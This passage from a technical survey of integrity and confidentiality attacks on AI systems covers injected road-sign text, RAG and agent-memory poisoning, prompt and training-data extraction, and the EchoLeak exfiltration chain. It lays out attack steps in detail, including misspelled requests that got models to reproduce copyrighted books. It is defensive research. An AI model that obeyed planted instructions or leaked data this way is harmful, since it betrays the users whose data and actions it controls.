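The distinction between attacks on perception and attacks on decisions isn't strict. CHAI's tracking attack is similar to the apple with the label, since the lettering makes the model mistake an ordinary car for a police car. Conversely, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes a billboard pattern optimised to change a model's steering directly.

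Burbano and colleagues suggest that certified patch defences might extend to written commands, since a sign, like a patch, covers a limited area. That looks difficult for driving. A defence like PatchCleanser hides parts of the picture and relies on the right answer staying the same, but the right answer changes if the hidden part is a genuine stop sign.

### Signs that a car has to obey

A self-driving car can't treat instructions from strangers as suspect the way an email assistant can, because strangers put up every road sign it encounters. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) measured how much a driving planner depends on signs by hiding what each sign meant while leaving the plate in the scene. Across 580 pairs of simulated drives, compliance with the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Compliance stayed at 100% only for a pedestrian crossing, where the road markings and the people gave the planner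 the same information.

Removing text from images is a very effective defense for machines that don't need to read. Samarakoon and colleagues used software to paint over all writing before the model saw the picture, and none of the 5,400 attacks succeeded. The robot arm could still sort fruit without the text, but a robot that has to read medicine labels couldn't do its job. Telling the models to ignore written instructions in the scene cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o.

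Chang and colleagues gave seven models pictures containing either a misleading instruction or a helpful one. The tasks were mostly photo editing, where a helpful instruction might be a copyright notice. Without a defence, GPT-5 never followed a misleading instruction, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model ignores everything written in the scene. The team also gave a GPT-4o agent a filter that treated all such text as an attack. The filter blocked every instruction, whether misleading or helpful.

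Their own defence has three steps. The model first lists all the text and symbols in the picture. A second call compares this list with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. A third call writes the plan, following either the sign or the user. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of helpful instructions and still followed no misleading ones. Results for other models were similar, except for a small DeepSeek model that followed only 38% of the helpful ones.

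For driving, Chang and colleagues give two examples instead of success rates. In one, the unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, and in the other it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, it ignored the advertisement and stopped at the sign. The defence makes three calls instead of one, and the extra time matters in a moving car.

The judging step also can't distinguish a genuine "Road Closed" sign from a good forgery, because its rules concern whether an instruction makes sense, and a forged closure does. Once the step labels a sign helpful, the agent drops the user's request and follows only the sign. If the car can't check who put up a sign, it must treat real and forged signs alike, which is the same difficulty as with the forged travel approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

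Burbano and colleagues consider making machines authenticate whoever gives an instruction. They think this can work in a household, where a device can know everyone it should obey, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone. In their conference slides, they add that some legitimate signs move, which also limits checks against a map. A road worker with a hand-held sign, for example, may have real authority that no database records. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission.

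One way to apply this is to let signs make a car drive more cautiously, never less cautiously. A sign could then stop the car at an empty junction but couldn't send it into a crossing full of people, whatever its wording. This would prevent the worst of CHAI's driving results. An attacker could still cause needless stops, which are dangerous on a motorway, and the rule would cause trouble at roadworks, where a worker may direct cars into the oncoming lane.

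Robots that process audio have the same problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attacker who plays short, plausible safety warnings near a robot to make it halt. Instructing the robot to ignore these warnings would also make it ignore real ones. When defences prevented hard stops, the robots often still lost time, for example by repeatedly acknowledging the warning.

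### How close the tests are to cars on the road

CHAI attacked general-purpose models that chose the action themselves. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model in the company's driverless taxis instead supplies "hints" about unusual situations, because it is too slow and has too little spatial awareness to control the car. Other networks combine camera, lidar and radar data for immediate control. A separate safety system then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

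A written command to drive into pedestrians would have to get past all of that, but a command to take another route might not, because a detour breaks no physical limit or traffic law. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a vehicle is burning ahead and the language model can prompt the car to turn round, even though the lane is clear. A convincing false warning might have the same effect, but none of these studies tested a Waymo car.

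Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems. Waymo, which competes with these companies, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard. Its concern is still relevant to commands on road signs, because a system without an independent safety layer has fewer separate checks that could stop an injected command.

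The closest test to a sign attack on a carmaker-grade model is *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which altered text input instead of signs. It studied Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that reason in words before choosing a path. Misspellings, odd capitals and scrambled words in the text input pushed the car off its normal path in up to 72% of simulated drives. The attacker in the study had access to the text input but couldn't use the cameras. Small changes in text can therefore affect how such a model drives, but a roadside sign would have to reach it through the image.

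Distance also limits these attacks. In a simulated city, Ling and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o worked 84% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a square sign 75 centimetres wide fills 3% of a widescreen picture from 5 metres away, and about 0.2% from 20 metres. An attacker would have needed a sign closer to the size of a billboard to affect that model in time. Newer models can probably read smaller text, which helps them obey real signs but also makes them easier to attack from further away.

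## Poisoned document stores and agent memory

A false text in a company's document store, or in the notes an agent keeps about its user, can keep influencing answers for months, whereas a road sign can mislead a car only while it is in view.

### How a false passage reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the stored documents into passages, and a small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns that into a vector too. The software then scores every passage, typically by

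similarity = *q*₁*t*₁ + … + *qₙtₙ*

where *q* is the question's vector and *t* the passage's. If the question is (3, 1), a passage at (2, 1) scores 7 and one at (0, 4) scores 4. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, to the model's context, and the model bases its answer on them.

The search must therefore return the poisoned passage, and the passage must change the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, used a separate piece of text for each requirement. To change the answer, they had GPT-4 write a short false passage, such as a report that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. They then put the target question in front of it so that the search would find a close match and return the passage.

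The researchers chose 100 questions and inserted five texts for each into a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The attacker could not read the collection or query any part of the system. The table shows the results with Google's PaLM 2 and why the attack needs both pieces.

| Inserted text | Inserted texts that the search returned | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
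| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Across eight language models, the full attack succeeded on 88–97% of questions. In a collection of 8.8 million web texts, it still succeeded on 89–96%. A larger collection gives little protection, because the false passage only has to outscore the passages on its own topic.

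However, the system gave the model only five passages per question, so nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. The paper proposes an attack that needs only a single text describing the correct answer as outdated.

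Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried that attack on four system designs, all built on GPT-5-mini, using 921 questions. In the simplest design, the model read ten passages, at most one of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time. It succeeded 24.4% of the time in a design that lets the model write code to search and compare all the material on a topic. Both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack. A third design, in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debate, gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn thinks this may be partly because the tested version differed from the original design.

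*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models and found that no attack was the most effective on all of them.

Real systems also process documents before storing them. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work only when this processing leaves the poisoned text intact, for instance because the text is short. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that many systems re-sort the search results before the model sees them, which also weakens earlier attacks. Both papers present attacks designed to work despite these steps, so the protection may not last.

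Defences can cause errors of their own. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases, an effect that an overall attack success rate does not show.

### What an agent remembers

An agent's memory is a document store that the agent helps to write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides this memory into facts (such as the user's preferences), records of past tasks, and procedures for the agent to follow when a similar task comes up.

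An agent may save something because it reads an instruction to do so in a text, or because its system prompt includes an instruction to keep anything relevant. When the context is nearly full, software may also have a model summarise the conversation, which is called compaction. Some agents save the steps of a completed task as a new procedure. In later sessions, the agent either searches its memory or receives it automatically as part of the system prompt.

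Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack, in which the attacker can only write material that the agent reads while working. They ran the tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "saved" is the share of attempts that put the attacker's instruction into memory, and "used" is the share of saved instructions that affected a later session.

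| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, used | HERMES, saved | HERMES, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated so often that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact that seems worth saving | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
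| A made-up record of a successful task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task whose steps become a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For the order tied to a common reply, it is 0.76 × 0.93, or about 71%, on HERMES and about 9% on OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, which helps with long projects but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

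These figures come from one model, and others differ greatly in what they save. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about the user, and GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. In 200 tests aimed at an agent's later actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the planted memories.

### One hostile text, many sessions later

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such an attack lasts. They added a hostile instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks without further interference. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems.

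With a simple instruction, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The range was 30–71% when an automated search tailored the instruction to the memory system.

A saved instruction was not always retrieved or followed. The memory system Graphiti stored the simple version in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later tasks, because its search returns short facts instead of full records. For four of the five systems, the agent acted on the simple instruction in about a quarter of the tasks in which the system returned it.

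A poisoned entry can also lead to more entries that reinforce it. If an agent obeys a stored instruction, it may save a record of having done so, which then makes the instruction look like established practice.

In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded over time in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, the tailored attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps a core memory permanently in the context. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack on Letta never worked, and the highest rate for any system was 5.3% of tasks. In that system, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs. An agent with few memories is probably easier to poison than one that has worked for its user for a year.

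### How a note loses its author

Memory software often rewrites what the agent has read, and the new version may not mention who wrote the original. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that says to "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The agent's note calls this a "user workflow memory". When the agent retrieves the note in a later session, the instruction from a stranger's web page looks like the user's own habit.

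In scenarios based on everyday agent tasks, the models that wrote the notes disguised outside text in this way at least 96% of the time. The researchers had asked these small open models for helpful notes without telling them to track sources, so more careful instructions might reduce the rate. In another test, a filter for injected prompts did not lower the attack's 93% success rate, because rewriting had removed the suspicious wording along with the source.

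Rewriting text for storage can also remove the uncertainty in it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products a report that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both stored her new status as a fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

Kwon then gave five models different versions of the false claim and had them decide on Alice's access requests. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, they granted every request that administrator status would have justified. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference to only one model. Calling it a rumour reduced the wrongly granted requests to zero in four of the five. How confident a sentence sounded evidently affected the models' decisions more than where it came from.

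This can go wrong without an attacker, for instance if Alice was once an administrator and the agent's memory was never updated when she lost the role. Keeping the original wording helps in such cases, but not against an attacker who writes a confident lie.

### Permissions after compaction

A summary can cause the same confusion within a single long session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied Progent, a defence that determines from the user's request which actions the agent may take. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex compact long conversations automatically. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message, where Progent looks for the request.

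In one test, the user first gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which contained a different account number but no instructions. After compaction replaced the conversation with a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's permissions allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when it derived them from the summary, and never when it derived them from the user's own words. When the researchers let an agent continue under the permissions from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases.

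Progent normally derives permissions once per session, which keeps the summary out, but the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks that way. The researchers had changed Progent to derive new permissions for every request, which let the agent complete 41 of 60.

Advanced models flagged 219 of the 220 planted commands that they carried over into their summaries, but they rarely flagged an account number that a document stated as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove that if the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, a system that reads only the text accepts forged notices as often as real ones. The forged travel approval posed the same problem.

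They remedy this by keeping the user's messages word for word, each with a cryptographic tag, and showing Progent only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. The agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of 9, though it had completed 27 without compaction.

### Claims that give no orders

Neither the forged notice nor a false product review contains a command, so a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on their memory attacks. The best one caught 84% of the attacks with telltale patterns, such as an order to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records.

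*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies false claims made to an agent that is choosing between two software packages. One publisher falsely states in its own package description that the rival package is no longer under development. The agent installs that publisher's package, even though the rival is more recent and far more popular.

The researchers examined twelve published defences and concluded that none can tell this sentence from ordinary marketing. Some check where a text came from, but the description really is from the publisher. Others check whether outside text influenced the decision, but descriptions are supposed to do that. Still others check whether the action serves the user, but the user did ask for a package. The false claim still worked in all 72 test cases when each description was presented as its publisher's own statement. Models differed widely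 in a test where the agent had to call an installation tool. GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has **standing**, meaning the right to make a particular claim. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to declare a rival's package dead. Software can check standing without knowing whether the claim is true, because the catalogue records who published each package. A language model looks for claims about rivals, and the software deletes the sentences containing them before the agent decides again.

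The check flagged 0.9% of honest pairs of listings. Across 13 more models, deleting the flagged sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. An attacker who knew about the check found many wordings that passed it, but these changed only 1.7% of decisions.

A publisher can still lie about its own package, because it is entitled to describe it. The check also seems a poor fit for product reviews, since a reviewer makes claims about somebody else's product. A shop could require proof of purchase, but a dishonest customer would pass that test.

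### What memory defences cost

A memory system that refused to act on anything from outside would also ignore genuine updates, such as a supplier's new bank details sent by email. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the downside of such caution with six models in a simulated office. Over 60 sessions, the agent learned details from its user and from outside documents, some of them planted by an attacker.

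Motwani compared three setups. The first had no defence. The second showed the model a label with each memory's origin but left the decision to the model. In the third, software enforced the labels, so that an outside detail could not trigger a payment or send data until the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action and, from separate runs without an attacker, the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

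| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, labels | Attacks, enforced | Completed alone, no defence | Completed alone, labels | Completed alone, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
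| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Enforcement gave the same 86% for every model because of how Motwani designed the workload. It had 105 requests with a known right answer and 15 legitimate details that came only from outside. The user had to confirm or supply each of these details once, which accounts for the other 14% (15 of 105). How often the user must step in therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent needs, not on how often it uses them.

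Labels alone hurt the cautious models more than enforcement did. When the memory software merged the user's answer with an older note from outside, the result counted as untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. Enforcement avoided this by keeping the user's answer separate from the outside note.

Attacks could well succeed more often in real use. Motwani's simulated user always had the right answer, whereas a real user might copy an answer from the attacker's email. The simulated user also approved only one in ten of the planted details it saw. When it approved half of them, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. The planted texts were also simple and were not designed to get around the defence.

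### Persistence and repair

| Where the attacker's text is | How long it can have an effect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends, unless a summary or note carries it further | Start a new session |
| Document store | As long as searches return it | Find and delete the passage |
| Agent memory | Across sessions, possibly with new copies | Find and delete the note and everything based on it |
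| Trained weights | As long as anyone uses the model | Retrain, possibly from an earlier version |

Deleting a hostile document doesn't remove what an agent has already saved from it to memory. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without labels, the agent's notes didn't record where they came from, so 67–93% of the planted items it had saved remained, compared with none when labels were used. But the labels applied to whole sessions, so any true fact the agent noted in the same session would have been removed too.

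Saved procedures may be harder to repair than single facts. HERMES revises its procedures after using them, and Dash and colleagues warn that it treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Later steps can come to depend on the attacker's step, so deleting that step breaks the procedure.

A backdoor in a model's weights isn't a separate entry that can be deleted, and further training doesn't reliably remove it. A developer who finds the poisoned documents can remove them from the training data and retrain from a version of the model that predates them, if one exists. Retraining a large model costs far more than deleting a note, and companies that have built products on the old weights have to replace those weights too.

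## How integrity attacks differ from attacks on confidentiality

A company can retrain a poisoned model and delete a false note from an agent's memory, but it can't take back a customer list that the agent has sent to a stranger. Leaking the list is a loss of confidentiality. Attackers may also try to learn what was in a model's training data, how the model works, or what its hidden instructions are.

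### What attackers try to learn

In **membership inference**, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular text or record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for instance if everyone in the data was a patient at one clinic. Models tend to predict text they were trained on more accurately, so the attacker calculates a score *s*(*x*) from the model's predictions for the text *x* and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold.

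Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They compared members with non-members of similar wording and, where they could, similar quality and date. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

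When the two sets of text didn't match, the AUC of some attacks shifted by up to 0.42. Many older tests used poorly matched texts, so some of their results may reflect differences between the texts rather than what the model memorized. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no attack did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used an attack that takes much more computation because it trains many other models for comparison. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

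**Training-data extraction** gets a model to reproduce its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once and, in a single run each, produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers tried many randomly misspelled versions of the request. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

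Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was already known to have memorised, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of a private email could be recovered if it appeared in the training data once.

**Model extraction** uses a model's answers to copy the model. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes between copying a model's behaviour, by training another model on its answers, and recovering components such as its weights. Some information about the components is visible in the output. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector *h* of *d* numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

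scores = *Wh*

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *d* is typically a few thousand. If *d* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two basic lists. An attacker who collects enough lists can therefore find *d* by counting the basic lists needed to produce them all. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers went further in 2024 and recovered part of the weights of commercial language models.

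Finding out which model an application uses takes much less effort. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions, even if the application adds an unknown system prompt.

System prompt extraction is an attempt to get a model to reveal its developer's standing instructions. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try 28 questioning techniques and learn which ones worked on each target. By their measure, it succeeded on all 41 commercial models. They didn't have the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar answers. They could check one result against a prompt in published software, and the two texts were very similar (0.94, where 1 means identical). But consistent answers can still be false,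 since about 27% of the models named the wrong developer.

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) could compare the prompts they extracted with the originals. The text they recovered from GPT-4o was 75% similar in meaning to the original but contained only 31% of the key terms, such as tool names and rules. A thief may therefore learn the general meaning of a prompt without the details that make it work. Longer prompts were harder to extract.

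### Two rules for the flow of information

Long before language models, the US military needed computers on which people with different security clearances could work. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a mathematical model of what security means on such a machine. In the notation of Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, every running program *s* and every file *o* has a secrecy level *λ*:

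*s* may read *o* only if *λ*(*s*) ≥ *λ*(*o*)

*s* may write to *o* only if *λ*(*s*) ≤ *λ*(*o*)

The first rule keeps a program from reading secrets above its level, and the second keeps it from copying a secret into a file that people with lower clearance can read. Sandhu explains that the second rule applies to programs and not to their users, because an honest user may be running a text editor with hidden code that copies every file it opens. An AI assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email is much like that editor.

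In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect data from improper changes. Every program and file also gets an integrity level *ω*:

*s* may read *o* only if *ω*(*s*) ≤ *ω*(*o*)

*s* may write to *o* only if *ω*(*s*) ≥ *ω*(*o*)

In Biba's model, a trusted program can read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and an untrusted program can't change trusted data. Biba compared a direct attack on a system to an assault with a knife, and an indirect one, through data the system uses, to poisoning a person's food. Data poisoning and prompt injection are indirect in this sense.

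Suppose an email assistant uses two secrecy levels and two integrity levels. Private data has secrecy level 1 and public data has level 0. The user's data has integrity level 1 and a stranger's text has level 0. The assistant is at level 1 on both scales because it has to read private mail and update the user's calendar.

A stranger writes that Tuesday's meeting is cancelled, and the assistant deletes it from the calendar. On another day, the user asks the assistant to send a client a project summary, and the assistant mistakenly includes salaries from the user's notes.

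| What the assistant does | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the stranger's email (secrecy 0, integrity 0) | Holds, as 1 ≥ 0 | Broken, as 1 is not ≤ 0 |
| Changes the calendar (1, 1) | Holds, as 1 ≤ 1 | Holds, as 1 ≥ 1 |
| Reads the salary notes (1, 1) | Holds, as 1 ≥ 1 | Holds, as 1 ≤ 1 |
| Emails the salaries to the client (0, 0) | Broken, as 1 is not ≤ 0 | Holds, as 1 ≥ 0 |

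The false cancellation reveals nothing to anyone, and the salaries are correct figures from a reliable source, so each rule can hold while the other fails. Data poisoning also satisfies the secrecy rule, because text from a public web page moves up into a company's private training data, which Bell and LaPadula allow. Sandhu notes that their rules even let a program with no clearance damage a secret file, as long as it doesn't read the file.

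Applied strictly, Biba's rule would make the assistant useless, since it couldn't open a stranger's email. MITRE's report also describes two looser policies. One of them, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything, but the program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The assistant could then summarise the stranger's email but could no longer change the calendar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies this policy to agents. Biba warned of the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior": the level never rises again, so a program can lock itself out of its own work until somebody restarts it.

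Under the ring policy, a program may read anything without lowering its integrity level, but it must check for itself that what it reads is sound. An AI assistant without outside safeguards works this way, relying on a language model that may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to check.

A single scale wouldn't work for both secrecy and integrity. Biba's example is a database of transport routes, which many people need to read but very few should be able to change. Sandhu shows that if one label served both purposes, programs could read and write only at their own level, so no information could move between levels. For this reason, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives an agent's data separate labels for secrecy and integrity.

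Sandhu points out that the two models are mathematically the same, with the order reversed. In practice, secrecy is easier to guarantee than integrity. According to *Access Control*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, a program can't leak a secret without reading it, but can introduce bad information without reading any. For example, an assistant that never sees the salaries can't reveal them, but it may still delete the wrong meeting even if it never sees a stranger's email.

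### Success, detection and repair

A confidentiality attack can be useful even if it only partly succeeds, since an attacker may benefit from extracting half a book or guessing slightly better about a patient. But the information has to reach the attacker, who must also be able to distinguish it from something the model made up. An integrity attack may work without returning any information to the attacker, as when someone makes a car brake by putting a false stop sign beside a road.

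Copying a secret leaves the original unchanged, so the victim can notice only the queries or the outgoing data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in a model extraction attack can look ordinary, and that only the pattern across many queries becomes suspicious. An integrity attack changes an answer or an action, so the victim may notice something, such as a missing meeting. However, a backdoor gives no sign until its trigger appears, and a slightly biased summary may never look wrong to someone who hasn't read the original.

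The victim of a data theft can't make a stolen secret private again. They can sometimes make it useless, for instance by changing a stolen password, but a patient can't change their medical history. A corrupted calendar is easier to repair if there is a backup and someone knows when it was last correct. But repair doesn't reverse what the system has already done because of the corruption. Restoring the calendar doesn't bring back a missed meeting, and retraining a driving model doesn't undo a crash.

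Encryption and access control protect secrets well because they can keep the wrong people from reading them. They do much less to protect an AI assistant's judgement. The assistant has to work from the decrypted text, and an encrypted email with a valid signature can still contain a lie. Access control determines which files the assistant may open and which tools it may use, but not what it concludes from a file. An attacker who can influence those conclusions can exploit the assistant's permissions.

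### From a corrupted answer to a stolen file

This happened to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack, which exploited the flaw CVE-2025-32711, got past each safeguard:

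1. The attacker sends an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts doesn't recognise them.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search returns the attacker's email along with internal material, and all of it enters the model's context.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. Another filter is supposed to remove outside links, but misses this one because of its unusual format.
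4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically, which sends the address, and the secret in it, over the network. The software accepts images only from approved addresses, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker had no account at the company, and Copilot used only the employee's access rights. The attack breaks Biba's rule when a trusted assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, and Bell and LaPadula's rule when private data leaves the company.

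Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. An earlier flaw in the same product, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, worked only if the user clicked a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in which an email contained hidden instructions to search the inbox and send what the agent found to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and the company's network might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there were no known victims.

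*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes what such cases have in common. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison lists 14 products in which people had reported this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and February 2025, and advises users never to combine all three abilities. Later cases fit the same description. A 2025 post in Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes how hidden text on a web page got Google's programming tool Antigravity to collect passwords and code and send them away through its browser.

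Removing any of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, but only removing the second prevents the injection. An assistant that can't send anything out can still delete a meeting because a stranger told it to. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed these holes by blocking the route the data took out. That protects the secrets, but the model is still just as easy to mislead.

Poisoned training data can also make a model leak more. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds examples to a training set can learn more about other people's examples in it. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the data. A model might give the record's correct label a probability of 90% without having seen the record, because similar records have that label, and 95% after training on it. That gap is too small to be much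 use. The attacker therefore adds several copies of the record with a wrong label. The model might now give the correct label 5% if the real record is missing and 40% if it is there, which is easy to tell apart. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

More recent work uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of poisoned data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three models produced long word-for-word passages from copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other novels. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes extracting pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT in a similar way. In these experiments, the person who changed the model also received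 the text, whereas the poisoner in *Truth Serum* corrupts a model that somebody else trains.

### From a stolen model to a corrupted answer

An attacker can also steal a model to prepare an integrity attack, developing adversarial examples on the copy and then using them on the original. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* traces this technique to 2017 work by Papernot and colleagues on image classifiers.

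The most accurate copy of a model isn't necessarily the best one for planning an integrity attack. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished between a copy that matches the original on natural inputs and one that matches it even on adversarial inputs. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs only the first kind, but an attacker who wants to mislead a car benefits more from the second, because a pattern that fools the copy is then more likely to fool the car.

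Attackers who target a language model application often don't need to copy its model. Once they know which model it uses, they can rent the same one and practise on it. *From Models to Services* mentions using tools such as LLMmap to identify the model for this purpose. A stolen system prompt would make the practice version more like the real application.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a stolen prompt helps an attacker, by adding the extracted text to a prompt injection. Even with the least useful extraction method, this raised the injection's success rate on a GPT-4o chatbot by 6.67 percentage points. However, the injections with and without the stolen text were also worded differently, so the stolen text may not explain the whole increase. The attacker was also only trying to make the chatbot print a harmless sentence.

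### Classifying by method or by result

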